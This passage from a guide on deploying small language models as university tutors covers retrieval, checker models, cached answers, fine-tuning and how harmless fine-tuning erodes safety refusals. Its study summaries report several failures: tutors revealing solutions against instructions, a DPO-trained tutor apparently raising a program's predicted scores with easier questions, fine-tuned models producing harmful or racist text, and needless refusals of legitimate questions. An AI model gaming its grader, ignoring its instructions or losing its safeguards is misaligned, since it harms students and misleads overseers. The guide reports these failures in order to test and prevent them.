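The similarity score between a question and a passage is 1 if the lists of numbers representing them point in the same direction and near 0 if they have little in common. Unless someone sets a minimum score, the program returns the closest passages even when the notes contain nothing on the subject, and the model receives them as if they were relevant. A minimum helps, but the right setting depends on the embedding model and the course, so someone has to find it by trial.

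Even a working search misses much of the needed information. In one of Wang and Lawrence's tests, the retrieved passages scored 0.59 for recall, a measure of how much of that information they contain. Recall rose to 0.68 after an AI model edited the course documents, but the answers hardly improved.

Questions that link several topics are particularly hard because no single passage contains the answer. Abraham's *SLMs Meet GraphRAG* describes a hint system for cybersecurity exercises that had this problem, and students who used it were unsure whether the hints answered their questions. A newer version searches a knowledge graph, which stores concepts and the links between them. Cybersecurity instructors preferred its hints almost three to one. Building a graph for a new course takes much more work than splitting up a set of notes.

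**Inserting the passages.** The model can ignore the passages it receives and answer from memory, or it can fix on the wrong one.

The tutoring program, rather than the model, should add the citation to each answer, because the program has a record of which passages it inserted into the prompt. A page number written by the model is predicted text, like the rest of the answer, and can be wrong. Even if the page number is correct, the page may not support the answer. If the tutor also displays the sentence it relied on, a student can check the answer in a few seconds.

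### What course text adds

Wang and Lawrence's test had 241 questions, 83% of which a model could answer from general knowledge. A large model broke each answer into statements and compared them with a reference answer to produce a correctness score between 0 and 1. An answer loses points for true statements that the reference leaves out, so a score of 0.58 doesn't mean 42% of the answer is false. The table gives the scores for the general questions.

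| Model | Without course text | With course text |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.508 | 0.543 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.482 | 0.562 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.514 | 0.580 |
| Phi-3 14B | 0.502 | 0.564 |
| GPT-4o | 0.540 | 0.588 |

When given course text, all four small models scored at least as high as GPT-4o did without it. These models date from 2024, but a similar result is plausible for newer ones because the text supplies the information a small model is most likely to lack.

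The gain was larger on questions about the course itself, such as its deadlines and policies. The models averaged 0.320 on these questions without course text, and the small models scored between 0.472 and 0.557 with it. These scores were still lower than those on general questions, often because the search missed the right passage or the documents didn't contain the answer.

The quality of the notes also seems to explain why course text helped more in one database course than in another. It raised the average score from 0.56 to 0.67 in the introductory course but only from 0.57 to 0.60 in the advanced one, where the uploaded material often lacked the necessary detail. Slides often leave out what the lecturer explains aloud, so retrieval can't find it. Wang and Lawrence advise instructors to start with the syllabus and answers to common questions.

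### When the passages make answers worse

Hevia and colleagues found that retrieval lowered accuracy in their biology tutor. They tested models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, giving each model the two closest textbook passages. Two models with 135 million parameters scored 20% to 22% with or without the passages, no better than guessing, so their scores can't be used to judge retrieval. Results from the larger SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, are more informative. The researchers also tested it with the correct answer provided, and with a database of the test's own questions and answers in place of the textbooks.

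| What SmolLM2 1.7B received with the question | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.0 |
| Two textbook passages | 33.0 |
| The letter of the correct answer | 95.8 |
| The letter and two textbook passages | 73.1 |
| The closest entry in the question database | 58.8 |
| The two closest entries in the question database | 30.8 |

Their explanation is that small models struggle with long inputs. But two 300-token passages are only about a page of text, and the last two rows of the table make length an even less likely cause, because the database entries were only a line or two each. Adding a second entry cut accuracy by almost half, although the first would normally have been the same question the model was answering. More probably, the model couldn't tell which of the two answers belonged to its question.

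The scoring may also exaggerate the problem, because the model had to answer by choosing a letter, which a tutor explaining mitosis in its own words doesn't have to do. Even when given only the text of the correct option, the model chose the matching letter just 50.4% of the time.

SmolLM2 dates from 2024, and newer models of that size may handle passages better. Phi-3 3.8B improved with retrieval in Wang and Lawrence's test, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show at what size passages start to help. A lecturer can test whether passages help a particular model by asking it the same questions with no passage, with the right passage chosen by hand, and with the right passage plus an irrelevant one. If the third set of answers is clearly worse than the second, the tutor should insert only the best passage, or the university should use a different model.

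### A hallucination rate of zero

Katharakis and colleagues report the most favourable result for retrieval. They tested eight open-weight models on 21 theory questions that could have come up in the course's oral exam and 29 questions from assignments. Each model answered the set ten times. The average hallucination rate was 37.19% without retrieval and 0% with it. They describe the models as having 7 to 17 billion parameters, but one of them, Llama 4 Scout, has 109 billion in total and uses 17 billion for each token, so it isn't a small model.

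A count of zero in a small sample is compatible with a fair number of errors in real use. Suppose a tutor gives false answers to a share *p* of all the questions that students might ask. The probability that it makes no errors on *n* independent questions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that could still plausibly produce a clean result, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

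Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a tutor answers 50 test questions without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. This estimate comes from the rule of three, which divides three by the number of questions. The exact limit is 5.8%. If 200 students each ask ten questions a week, a 6% error rate would mean 120 false answers a week. To show that the rate is below 1%, a tutor would have to answer about 300 different questions without an error.

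Eight models each answered 50 questions ten times, giving 4,000 answers, for which the rule would put the limit at less than 0.1%. But the rule assumes independent trials. A model that can explain the rank–nullity theorem once can usually do it ten times, so the repetitions reveal little about how it would answer other questions. The rule also assumes that the test questions resemble those of real students. The researchers chose well-formed questions that fit the course, whereas students also ask vague questions and ones that start from a misunderstanding.

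The grading gives further reason to doubt the hallucination rate of zero. The system's developers graded its answers themselves, and they don't define what they counted as a hallucination. With retrieval, Gemma 3 answered an average of only 10 of the 21 theory questions accurately and thoroughly, and Mistral answered 15. For the rate to be zero, all the failed answers must have been incomplete or unhelpful without containing anything false. That is possible, but a different grader might well have counted some of them as hallucinations.

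It is also unclear whether every model used the course text. During development, the researchers asked each model six times who the course instructor was, which the slides stated. Five of the eight models answered from the slides every time, but Gemma 3 did so only twice and Llama 3.1 never did. One question about a name is a poor measure of how Llama 3.1 handles a passage on eigenvalues. But if a model did not use the passages, something other than retrieval must have removed its errors.

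A drop from 37% to almost nothing is too large to be chance in a sample of 50 questions, so retrieval helped a great deal in this course if the grading was roughly right. The study can't show how many false answers would remain.

Its results for assignments show the risk of choosing a tutor by accuracy alone. A good response to an assignment question guided the student through the steps without giving the solution. Gemma 3, the weakest model on theory, averaged 27.9 good responses to the 29 assignment questions. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout averaged 2.9 and 3.2, although they had answered 20.6 of the 21 theory questions well.

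### A second model as a checker

A tutor can also pass each question and answer to a second model that looks for problems before the student sees the answer. *Small Models, Big Support* (Reza, Mazur and colleagues, 2025) describes a local system with such a check at John Abbott College in Montreal. Teachers use it to write physics lab exercises and grading guides and to help assess student work. A main model with 3 to 7 billion parameters writes the text, and a second model with about 3 billion parameters checks it.

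The researchers tested Llama 3.2 3B as the checker on 50 examples. It judged whether each request concerned physics or lab materials, and whether the request and the expected response were safe. It was right about relevance in 44 cases, about safety in 45 and about both in 41, or 82%. With so few examples, the true figure could be from about 69% to 90%.

They also present the checker as a defence against hallucination, but they didn't test whether it can recognise a false statement about physics, and there is reason to doubt that it can. When Llama 3.2 3B wrote lab exercises with course text supplied, a larger model rated their accuracy at 3.0 out of 5, compared with 4.2 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that makes factual mistakes in its own writing will probably also miss some in the text it checks.

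A more promising task for a small checker model is to decide whether the retrieved passage supports the answer. This takes careful reading but little knowledge of the subject. However, it can't catch an error that is already in the course notes.

A test of a checker should report the share of false answers caught and the share of correct answers blocked as separate figures, rather than overall accuracy, because most of the answers a checker sees will be correct. Suppose that 5% of a tutor's answers are false, and that the checker catches 90% of those but also blocks 10% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it would block 45 of the 50 false ones and 95 correct ones. About two thirds of the blocked answers would be correct, which would soon irritate students.

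The check also takes time and memory. On the Raspberry Pi 4 described in the previous section, Llama 3.2 3B would occupy another 2 GB and would have to process the whole exchange before the student saw any of the answer. The delay would matter much less on a campus server with a good graphics card.

### Stored answers

Many students in a course ask the same things, so a tutor can save time by caching answers, or storing them for reuse. Lamouille and colleagues propose this for their study robot. The program embeds each question, compares it with stored questions and passages of course text, and scores the best match. If the score is above a high threshold, the student gets the stored answer. If it falls between that threshold and a lower one, a small model answers using retrieved text. If it is below the lower threshold, a larger model answers. The program then stores the new answer from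 either model. The researchers describe the design as preliminary and haven't tested it or set the thresholds.

Nobody checks an answer before the program stores it, so the program can repeat a false answer to every student who asks the same question. Suppose 40 students ask why planes can fly, and the model gets this wrong 5% of the time. If the program doesn't store answers, about two students receive a false explanation, and they may notice when they compare notes with friends. If it does, all 40 receive the same answer, which has a 5% chance of being false. The average number of false explanations is the same, but students can no longer spot one by comparing notes.

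The design also stores the riskiest answers. A question that resembles nothing in the course material goes to the larger model, which answers without any retrieved text. The system stores that answer and gives it instantly to the next student whose question closely matches the first. Closely matching questions can also need different answers. For example, "Why do we divide by n − 1 for a sample?" and "Why do we divide by n for a population?" are similar enough that one stored answer might go to both students.

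Storing answers works much better if a person has checked them. Wang and Lawrence added question-and-answer pairs edited by teaching staff to the course material, then tested Llama 3 70B on 723 rephrased versions of the questions. Its correctness score rose from 0.464 to 0.641 with lenient instructions and from 0.501 to 0.655 with strict ones. The test was favourable because every question closely resembled a stored one, and the model was large. Their system also used the stored pairs differently, since the model read them and wrote a new answer, which it could adapt to the question.

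A lecturer who wants the speed of stored answers can hold new ones in a queue and release each one after reading it. This is manageable because a few dozen questions probably account for much of the traffic in most courses. The program should also record the source passage for each stored answer, so that it can delete the answer when the lecturer corrects that passage.

### When the tutor should decline

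A tutor should answer only when it is likely enough to be right, and how likely depends on how much harm a false answer does. If a correct answer scores 1, a false one scores −*c* and declining scores 0, then answering is better than declining only if the probability of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*). In the Artificial Analysis test, *c* is 1, so the threshold is 50%. If a lecturer thinks a false explanation does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, *c* is 4 and the threshold is 80%.

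Small models can't reliably report how likely their answers are to be correct, so the program needs rules that don't depend on the model's confidence. The need is clearest for questions about the course itself. If a student asks when the second problem set is due and the search finds no passage that states the date, the tutor should decline to answer, because any date the model gave would be invented. The same applies to questions about grading rules, permitted aids and what the exam will cover.

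General questions need a looser rule. Wang and Lawrence point out that a tutor restricted to the course material may refuse questions that the model could have answered well without it. If the notes don't define logarithms, the tutor can still explain them, as long as it tells the student that the explanation doesn't come from the course. It should decline if the question depends on an exact name, date, quotation or reference that no passage supplies, since small models are weakest on such details and a student can't spot the error. If two passages contradict each other, the tutor should show both and refer the student to the lecturer.

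Instructing a model to say when it doesn't know isn't enough. When Wang and Lawrence gave models strict instructions of this kind, some models didn't answer some questions at all. Phi-3 3.8B was the most affected, while the GPT models weren't affected. A lecturer should therefore test the tutor on questions that the notes answer and questions that they don't, and count unnecessary refusals as well as false answers. If refusals aren't counted, a model can look better than it is, as MiniCPM5-1B does with its rate of 1%.

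A refusal should also include where the student might find the answer. "The notes don't give the deadline; check the course page or ask in Thursday's tutorial" is more useful than "I don't know". If the tutor runs on a campus server that keeps a log, the lecturer can also use the declined questions to see which pages of the notes are missing.

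## Training the model to teach, and checking its safeguards afterwards

A tutor that answers correctly from the lecture notes can still give a student the full solution to a graded exercise. The easiest way to prevent this is an instruction such as "give hints, never the solution". If the model doesn't reliably follow the instruction, the university can fine-tune it on examples of good tutoring. But fine-tuning can weaken the model's safeguards even when the training examples contain nothing harmful, so the fine-tuned model needs a new safety test.

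### Why instructions often fail

An instruction such as "give hints" is only text placed before the conversation. At every turn, it has to outweigh the model's training to give users what they ask for, however often the student asks.

Even a low failure rate per turn adds up over a conversation. In *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) gave an untuned Llama 3.1 8B written rules for good mathematics tutoring. GPT-4o judged that Llama held back the final answer in 94% of turns. If each turn independently has a 6% chance of revealing the answer, the chance that the model reveals it within *n* turns is 1 − 0.94ⁿ, which is 27% for five turns and 46% for ten.

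*SocraticRepair* (Kopytskyi, Seyedebrahimi and Yang, 2026) found almost exactly this pattern when GPT-4o served as a Socratic tutor, one that teaches by asking questions. GPT-4o gave away the solution too early in 7.43% of its turns but in 33.3% of its conversations, which averaged five rounds. For five rounds, the same formula predicts 32%. Small models can do much worse. *TACT* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5 4B on 78 situations from real English lessons, and the model gave away the answer or helped too much in 34.6% of them.

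A tutor can also solve most of a problem for the student without stating the final answer. In one problem from Scarlatos and colleagues' test, a trader buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 per half dozen, and the student has to find the profit on 50 dozen. GPT-4o's reply gave the cost of half a dozen ($25) and the profit on it ($5), which left the student little more than a multiplication. GPT-4o also served as the judge and scored this reply 10 out of 10.

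Instructions are still worth trying first, because they take almost no effort to write and don't change the model's parameters. The lecturer should test them on whole conversations in which the student keeps asking for the answer.

### How supervised fine-tuning works

In supervised fine-tuning, each training example consists of a conversation up to some point and the reply that a good tutor gave next. The training program computes how likely the model was to write that reply, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make it more likely. It tries to minimise a number called the loss:

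*L*(*θ*) = −Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁; *θ*)

Here *θ* stands for the parameters, *x* for everything before the reply (the instructions, the exercise and the earlier messages) and *y*ₜ for the reply's *t*-th token. If the model gave a token a probability of 50%, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At 1%, it adds 4.6. Most of the loss therefore comes from tokens the model was unlikely to write.

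The sum covers only the tutor's tokens. The model receives the student's messages as part of *x*, but the program doesn't score it on predicting them, because that would also train it to reproduce students' mistakes. A conversation with ten tutor replies yields ten training examples.

A low loss shows only that the model imitates its examples closely, so the quality of the examples matters. Scarlatos and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on replies written by crowd workers playing the tutor. The model's overall rating from the judge, GPT-4o, fell from 7.2 to 4.7 out of 10, probably because many of these replies just told the student to try again. Training the model instead on 3,080 replies from GPT-4o raised the rating to 8.9, though GPT-4o may favour its own style.

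### Training a small part of the model

Training every parameter of a 7-billion-parameter model takes far more memory than running it, because the program has to store several extra numbers for each parameter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this by freezing the original parameters and training a small correction to them. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, write the corrected matrix as

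*W*′ = *W* + (*α*/*r*) *BA*

where *W* is the frozen matrix and *B* and *A* are two narrow matrices that the program trains. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, *B* has 4,096 rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and 4,096 columns. Their product has the same shape as *W*, so the two can be added. The developer chooses the rank *r* and the number *α*, which sets the strength of the correction.

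The full matrix contains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, *B* and *A* contain 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers each, so the program trains 131,072 numbers, 0.8% as many as in the full matrix. The low rank limits how complex the correction can be. Such a correction seems to be enough for a new style of reply, but a university shouldn't count on it to teach the model a whole course.

A common variant, QLoRA, also stores the frozen parameters in 4 bits during training. Sharma, Pea and Subramonyam (2026) used it in *CONVOLEARN* to train models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on a single data-centre graphics card. The trained correction, called an adapter, can stay in a separate file. Koutcheme, Dainese and Hellas point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Programming Feedback* that removing the adapter restores the original model, which is useful if the trained one fails a later test.

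### Training on tutoring conversations

Sharma and colleagues collected their training data from 323 certified American teachers. Each teacher taught Earth science to a middle-school student simulated by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and practised techniques such as asking for evidence or prompting the student to reflect. The researchers kept 2,134 conversations of about 20 messages and used the best 1,250 to fine-tune Mistral 7B, holding back 15% for testing.

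Another 31 teachers then rated new conversations from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had produced them. The trained Mistral averaged 3.49, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 3.56 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 3.82. The gap between Mistral and Claude has a standard error of 0.12, so the trained model could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 points worse than Claude to 0.2 points better.

That is a good result for a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, but the teachers didn't rate Mistral before training, so their ratings don't measure how much the training helped. Claude and Gemini received only the name of the technique and a task instruction, and a fuller prompt might have improved their scores. The rated conversations were only four turns long, too short to test whether the tutor would give in to a persistent student.

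Kopytskyi and colleagues measured answer disclosure directly. Their tutor helps students debug Python programs by following a plan of three to eight steps, each covering something the student should understand or repair. At each turn it classifies the student's message (for example, as incorrect, confused or off topic), records which steps the student has completed and asks the next question. The conversation ends only when the code passes its tests and the student has shown that they understand every step, because students sometimes fix a bug by luck.

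GPT-5-mini played both student and tutor in 1,213 conversations about 419 faulty programs, while another model checked the messages. The researchers used 8,183 tutor replies from these conversations to fine-tune Qwen2.5-Coder 7B with LoRA at rank 32. They then compared the fine-tuned model with GPT-4o on 53 new programs, each with three types of simulated student.

| | SocraticRepair | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
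| Turns that gave away the solution early (%) | 1.88 | 7.43 |
| Conversations in which this happened (%) | 12.6 | 33.3 |
| Average number of rounds | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Technical correctness (out of 2) | 1.79 | 1.86 |
| Quality of questions (out of 2) | 1.63 | 1.45 |

The trained tutor gave away far fewer solutions, but still gave one away in about one conversation in eight. It was slightly less accurate than GPT-4o. A model judge scored disclosure and quality. A computer science student who scored 40 of the turns mostly agreed with the judge, but at these rates 40 turns would contain only about two disclosures.

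Planning was a more serious weakness. Of the 52 plans that the trained model wrote, 41 contained technical errors, so the researchers used plans from GPT-4o in the comparison. Each plan depends on the student's faulty code, so a university that did the same would send that code to an outside company. The researchers didn't test Qwen2.5-Coder with the same plans before training it, so some of the improvement may have come from the plans.

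A tutor can withhold the solution and still teach badly, for example by steering students away from workable ideas. *MUSE* (Cen and Sonkar, 2026) studied this with 150 programming problems, each with a slow, a better and a best solution. In one problem, the student must find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. When a simulated student suggested comparing every pair, which works but is slow, Llama 3.3 70B immediately pressed for a faster method. A more responsive tutor would let the student finish the slow solution before introducing a faster one.

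Google's Gemma 4 12B supported the student's approach, or gave advice that suited any approach, in 50.7% of conversations. When the student had a valid approach but a mistaken reason for it, the figure was 41.9%. Cen and Sonkar then fine-tuned the model on about 640 conversations written by OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B, which raised the figures to 60.6% and 59.6%. The trained tutor still redirected the student in about four in ten conversations.

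The researchers also scored what the tutor did after the student had finished, from −1 if it always moved to a worse method to 1 if it always moved to a better one. Training raised this score from 0.34 to 0.57 for students with sound reasoning. It reached 0.94 when the researchers also listed the known solutions in the model's instructions during training and testing. Lecturers usually have such solutions, but a tutor given them can reveal them to students. The students were programs, as in the other simulations. GPT-OSS 120B both wrote the training examples and judged the replies, which may have favoured the trained model.

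### Training on better and worse replies

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model only on replies it should imitate. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of replies to the same message, making the better reply more likely relative to the worse one.

Scarlatos and colleagues took their pairs from conversations about school mathematics problems. At each point they collected a human tutor's reply, one from GPT-4o and one each from two Llama models, and scored each reply as

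*s* = *λy* + (1 − *λ*)*r*

where *y* is the predicted probability that the student will answer the next question correctly, *r* is GPT-4o's rating of the teaching on a scale from 0 to 1, and *λ* is 0.5. Two replies formed a pair if their scores differed by more than 0.1. This produced 9,662 training pairs.

For a better reply *w* and a worse reply *l* to the same conversation *x*, the loss is

*L* = −log σ( *β* [ log (*p*(*w* | *x*) / *q*(*w* | *x*)) − log (*p*(*l* | *x*) / *q*(*l* | *x*)) ] )

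averaged over all pairs. Here *p* is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, and *q* is the probability from a frozen copy made before this stage. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

At the start *p* and *q* are equal, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training makes the better reply ten times as likely as before and the worse reply a tenth as likely, the bracket becomes 2 log 10, or about 4.6. With *β* = 0.1, the value the researchers used, the loss is still 0.49, so the model can reduce it a good deal by moving further from the frozen copy. With *β* = 0.5 the loss would be 0.10, so moving further could reduce it only slightly.

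The researchers applied DPO to the Llama model that they had already trained on GPT-4o's replies. The table shows the results on new conversations.

| Tutor | Predicted correct answers from students (%) | Accurate replies (%) | Final answer withheld (%) | Overall rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B with instructions | 43 | 82 | 94 | 7.2 |
| Trained on GPT-4o's replies | 47 | 95 | 99 | 8.9 |
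| The same model after DPO | 65 | 97 | 99 | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o with instructions | 49 | 99 | 99 | 9.4 |

DPO's largest gain, from 47% to 65%, is also the least certain because it is based on a program's predictions of students' answers, not on answers from real students. The same program had scored the replies used in training, so the model may have learned to raise the program's predictions without helping students more.

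The trained tutor seems to have done this mainly by asking easier questions. In the strawberry problem, it asked the student to divide $50 by 2, and the program predicted an 84% chance of a correct answer, compared with 59% after GPT-4o's reply. A small step like this can be good teaching, but a student can divide 50 by 2 without understanding profit. Two university students who compared 50 turns preferred the trained tutor, but they hardly agreed on which replies would lead to correct answers.

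Koutcheme and colleagues tested similar methods on incorrect programs that students had submitted in an introductory Python course. They trained two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and SmolLM2 1.7B, on programs from one or two semesters and tested them on a later one, which is close to how a university would use such a model. The models had to explain the first error in each program and give a hint. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples for supervised fine-tuning, then ranked replies for DPO.

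According to a panel of three model judges, the share of accurate explanations rose from 20.7% to 69.5% for Llama and from 29.5% to 73.0% for SmolLM2. Most of the gain came from the supervised stage, which alone raised Llama's share to 60.6%. The share of correct hints rose by about as much, from 27.4% to 77.8% for Llama, but the judges found only 14.2% of the final Llama model's hints informative.

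A human check suggests that the accuracy figures are too high. One of the researchers read 40 explanations from the untrained and trained models and found 8 accurate. The judges had accepted about 13, including 7 of those 8. If they were equally lenient with all the explanations, the true figure for the trained Llama would be nearer 40% than 70%, though the 40 explanations covered only five exercises. The researchers rely on the judges only to rank the models. A trained model of this size may therefore still mislead many beginners.

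Yang and colleagues used another method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), after supervised fine-tuning. The model writes several replies to the same message, a judge scores them, and training makes replies that score above the group's average more likely. The judge subtracts points for giving away the answer or doing the student's work. The trained Qwen3.5 4B did either in 2 of the 78 test situations (2.6%), down from 27 (34.6%).

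The test closely resembled the training, since the judges applied the same criteria in both. But in this study, 50 English learners also chatted with the tutors without knowing which was which. They rated the trained model 5.54 out of 7 and the untrained one 5.15, a much smaller improvement than the fall in disclosure suggests. The rating for helping learners to correct their own mistakes rose by only 0.20.

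### What the tutoring studies leave unmeasured

Only Yang and colleagues' study included real learners, and it collected their opinions but did not test what they had learned. The six studies therefore show that training can change how a tutor talks, but not that it helps students learn more. A tutor that withholds answers could leave some students stuck, and studies with simulated students can't show whether real ones would then give up and copy from a friend.

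Four of the studies used model judges to rate the accuracy of replies, but their main results don't include a test of the tutor model's subject knowledge before and after training. A model can learn to ask good questions and still make mistakes in the subject, as the faulty debugging plans show, and its questions can then lead a student to the wrong conclusion. The lecturer should repeat the course questions from "Choosing a model and a machine to run it" on the trained model.

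The main results also don't show whether the trained tutors still decline harmful requests. This matters because studies that tested for it, using other kinds of training data, often found that fine-tuning made models less likely to decline such requests.

### How harmless data weakens safeguards

In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open-weight models on datasets with no harmful material. They then asked each model 5,000 harmful questions and counted the unsafe answers. They also repeated most of the training after another model had rearranged the datasets' answers into clearly itemised text without changing their meaning.

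| Training data | Llama 3 (% unsafe) | Mistral (% unsafe) | Qwen2 (% unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Medical answers | 15.3 | 41.2 | 11.1 |
| Medical answers, rearranged | 4.5 | 37.7 | 6.3 |
| Python code | 4.3 | 29.8 | 3.2 |
| Python code, rearranged | 2.7 | 21.3 | 5.7 |
| Science and mathematics | 3.7 | 46.7 | 5.6 |
| Science and mathematics, rearranged | 1.5 | 12.2 | 5.3 |

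The medical data made all three models less safe. The science data, which is closer to what a tutor needs, almost tripled Mistral's rate of unsafe answers but slightly lowered Llama's. A university therefore can't assume that a dataset is safe for one model just because it did no harm to another.

One likely cause is forgetting. Worked mathematics problems never require a refusal, so training on them does nothing to preserve the parameters that refusals depend on. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found evidence that new content matters more than the training process. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on about 14,600 everyday questions with answers written by people, and it then complied with many more harmful requests. When they trained it on its own answers to the same questions, compliance rose only slightly.

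Fraser and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B each complied with more harmful requests after training on either of two general question-and-answer datasets. They describe both models as instruction-tuned but link to versions that aren't, so the models may have had few safeguards to lose. GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers trained through OpenAI's own service, complied with fewer harmful requests afterwards. They suspect that OpenAI adds its own protections, which a university that trains a downloaded model wouldn't have.

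The decline can also be sudden. Wang and colleagues tracked an automatic safety score (higher is safer) for Qwen3 8B as it trained on 5,000 harmless examples. The score fell from about 5 to 4 while the parameters were changing fastest, then dropped below 1 even though the changes had slowed. A good test result halfway through training is therefore weak evidence that the finished model is safe.

### Why safety scores change from run to run

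Models trained with the same recipe can get different safety scores. In the most extreme case that Fraser and colleagues found, one copy of Llama 3.2 1B complied with 73% of harmful requests, and another copy with the same training data and settings complied with 82%. The copies differed in their random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the order of the examples. On a benchmark of 440 requests, the second copy would fulfill about 40 more harmful requests than the first.

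The same model can also score differently when a test is repeated. Tutors usually pick tokens partly at random, and a number called the temperature sets how random the choice is. A model may therefore refuse a request once and comply the next time. Fraser and colleagues twice asked the same trained model to write an insult about Asian students. It criticised the request the first time and produced racist text the second. Scores varied more between repeated tests for trained models than for untrained ones.

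The scoring adds further uncertainty. The benchmark's automatic judge doesn't always agree with human raters, and it records only whether the model complied, not how harmful the reply was. It counted one vague sentence about the economy as compliance with a request for insults. A lecturer should therefore read some of the replies behind a score, and shouldn't treat a small difference between two single runs as evidence that one model is safer.

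### What helps

Mixing a few safety examples into the training data is the remedy with the strongest evidence. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) first trained Llama 2 7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on one of three harmless tasks: mathematics, coding, or deciding whether film reviews were positive. After ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics, the model gave unsafe answers to 66.0% of harmful requests, compared with 46.4% after coding and 6.2% after film reviews.

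They then tried several methods that keep earlier training from fading. The most reliable was dark experience replay, which stores some harmful requests together with the numerical scores that the safe model gave to possible next tokens. During the new training, the program repeatedly presents these requests and minimises

*L* = *L*(task) + *λ* ‖*f*(*x*) − *z*‖²

where *L*(task) is the ordinary loss on the new examples, *x* is a stored request, *z* is the safe model's stored scores, *f*(*x*) is the current model's scores and *λ* sets the weight of the second part. The further the model moves from its earlier response to harmful requests, the larger the penalty.

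| Method | Unsafe after mathematics (%) | Unsafe after coding (%) | Mathematics problems solved (%) | Coding problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 46.4 | 24.8 | 20.7 |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5 | 0.5 | 22.0 | 18.9 |
| Staying close to the safe model's internal values | 2.7 | 4.3 | 20.4 | 18.9 |
| Protecting important parameters | 44.8 | 8.7 | 23.8 | 8.5 |

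Replay needed only 250 safety examples alongside 5,000 mathematics problems, and it lowered scores by about three percentage points in mathematics and two in coding. Protecting important parameters failed to preserve the safeguards after mathematics training and more than halved performance on coding.

A model can also become too cautious. In a harder test, a tenth of the training data was harmful. After the mathematics training, the model with replay refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% for the model with ordinary fine-tuning. A chemistry or history tutor would get many such questions. The safety examples should include sensitive but legitimate questions with proper answers, and the university should count needless refusals as well as unsafe answers.

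The researchers had trained the safeguards themselves and still had the examples to replay. A university rarely has the developer's safety data, so it is less certain how well replay would work on a model it downloads. Before training, the university could record the model's responses to a public set of requests and replay those instead, but it would have to test whether this is enough.

Rearranging the answers takes fewer resources but is less dependable. In Li and colleagues' experiments, it undid nearly all the damage from the medical data for Llama 3 and most of it for Qwen2, but hardly any for Mistral. When the training data was code, rearranging the answers made Qwen2 slightly less safe. Fraser and colleagues also cite earlier work that associated lists in training data with more damage, so no answer format is reliably safe.

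A lecturer may also be able to train the model on its own words, by having it write several replies to each student message and keeping only the good ones. Fraser and colleagues' experiment suggests that this would do less damage than training on another writer's text, but they didn't test it with tutoring data. A content filter can catch some of what weakened safeguards let through (see "Handling inappropriate content and students in distress").

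### Quantisation and safeguards

There is less evidence on how quantisation affects safeguards. Fraser and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Kumar and others suggesting that models are more vulnerable at 2 bits than at 4 or 8. Compression to 2 bits also severely damages small models' accuracy, so there is little reason to use it for a tutor. The results are somewhat reassuring about 4 bits, but they don't show that every 4-bit version is as safe as the original model.

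A university might train an adapter on a 4-bit copy of a model, merge it into the 16-bit original and then compress the result into another 4-bit format for students' laptops. Each step changes the parameters, so a safety test of the first trained version doesn't cover the file that students download.

### When to retest

The university should treat any change to the weights as a new model. This includes a new adapter, another round of training on the same data, a merge, a different number of bits per weight and a file from another provider. Before students use the new model, the university should repeat three tests: the course questions, the conversations in which a student keeps asking for the answer, and a set of harmful and merely sensitive requests.

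The university should also run the tests on the original download, with the same instructions and temperature, to see what effect the training had. A published figure for another model can't replace this comparison, because rates vary between untrained tutors (see "Testing the tutor before students use it"). The university should run each safety test at least five times and look at the worst run as well as the average.

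The test also has to include enough harmful requests to distinguish weakened safeguards from chance. If the original gives 8 unsafe answers to 200 harmful requests and the new version gives 30, the safeguards have almost certainly weakened. If the new version gives 12, the difference could easily be chance, and the university needs to test more requests before deciding whether the safeguards have weakened. It should keep the previous file until the new one has passed all three tests, so the course can continue with the old tutor if the new one fails.

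## Handling inappropriate content and students in distress

A tutor with intact safeguards can still handle a message badly. It might refuse to tell a pharmacology student how an overdose harms the liver, or carry on with the lesson after a student writes that they don't want to be here any more. A filter that only sorts messages into safe and unsafe can't prevent both mistakes, because it might flag both messages even though they need opposite responses.

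### Four cases

| Case | Example | What the tutor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply to an ordinary question | A student asks why crime rates differ between cities, and the draft reply blames an ethnic group | Withhold the reply, try once more or show a fixed message, and save the case for staff |
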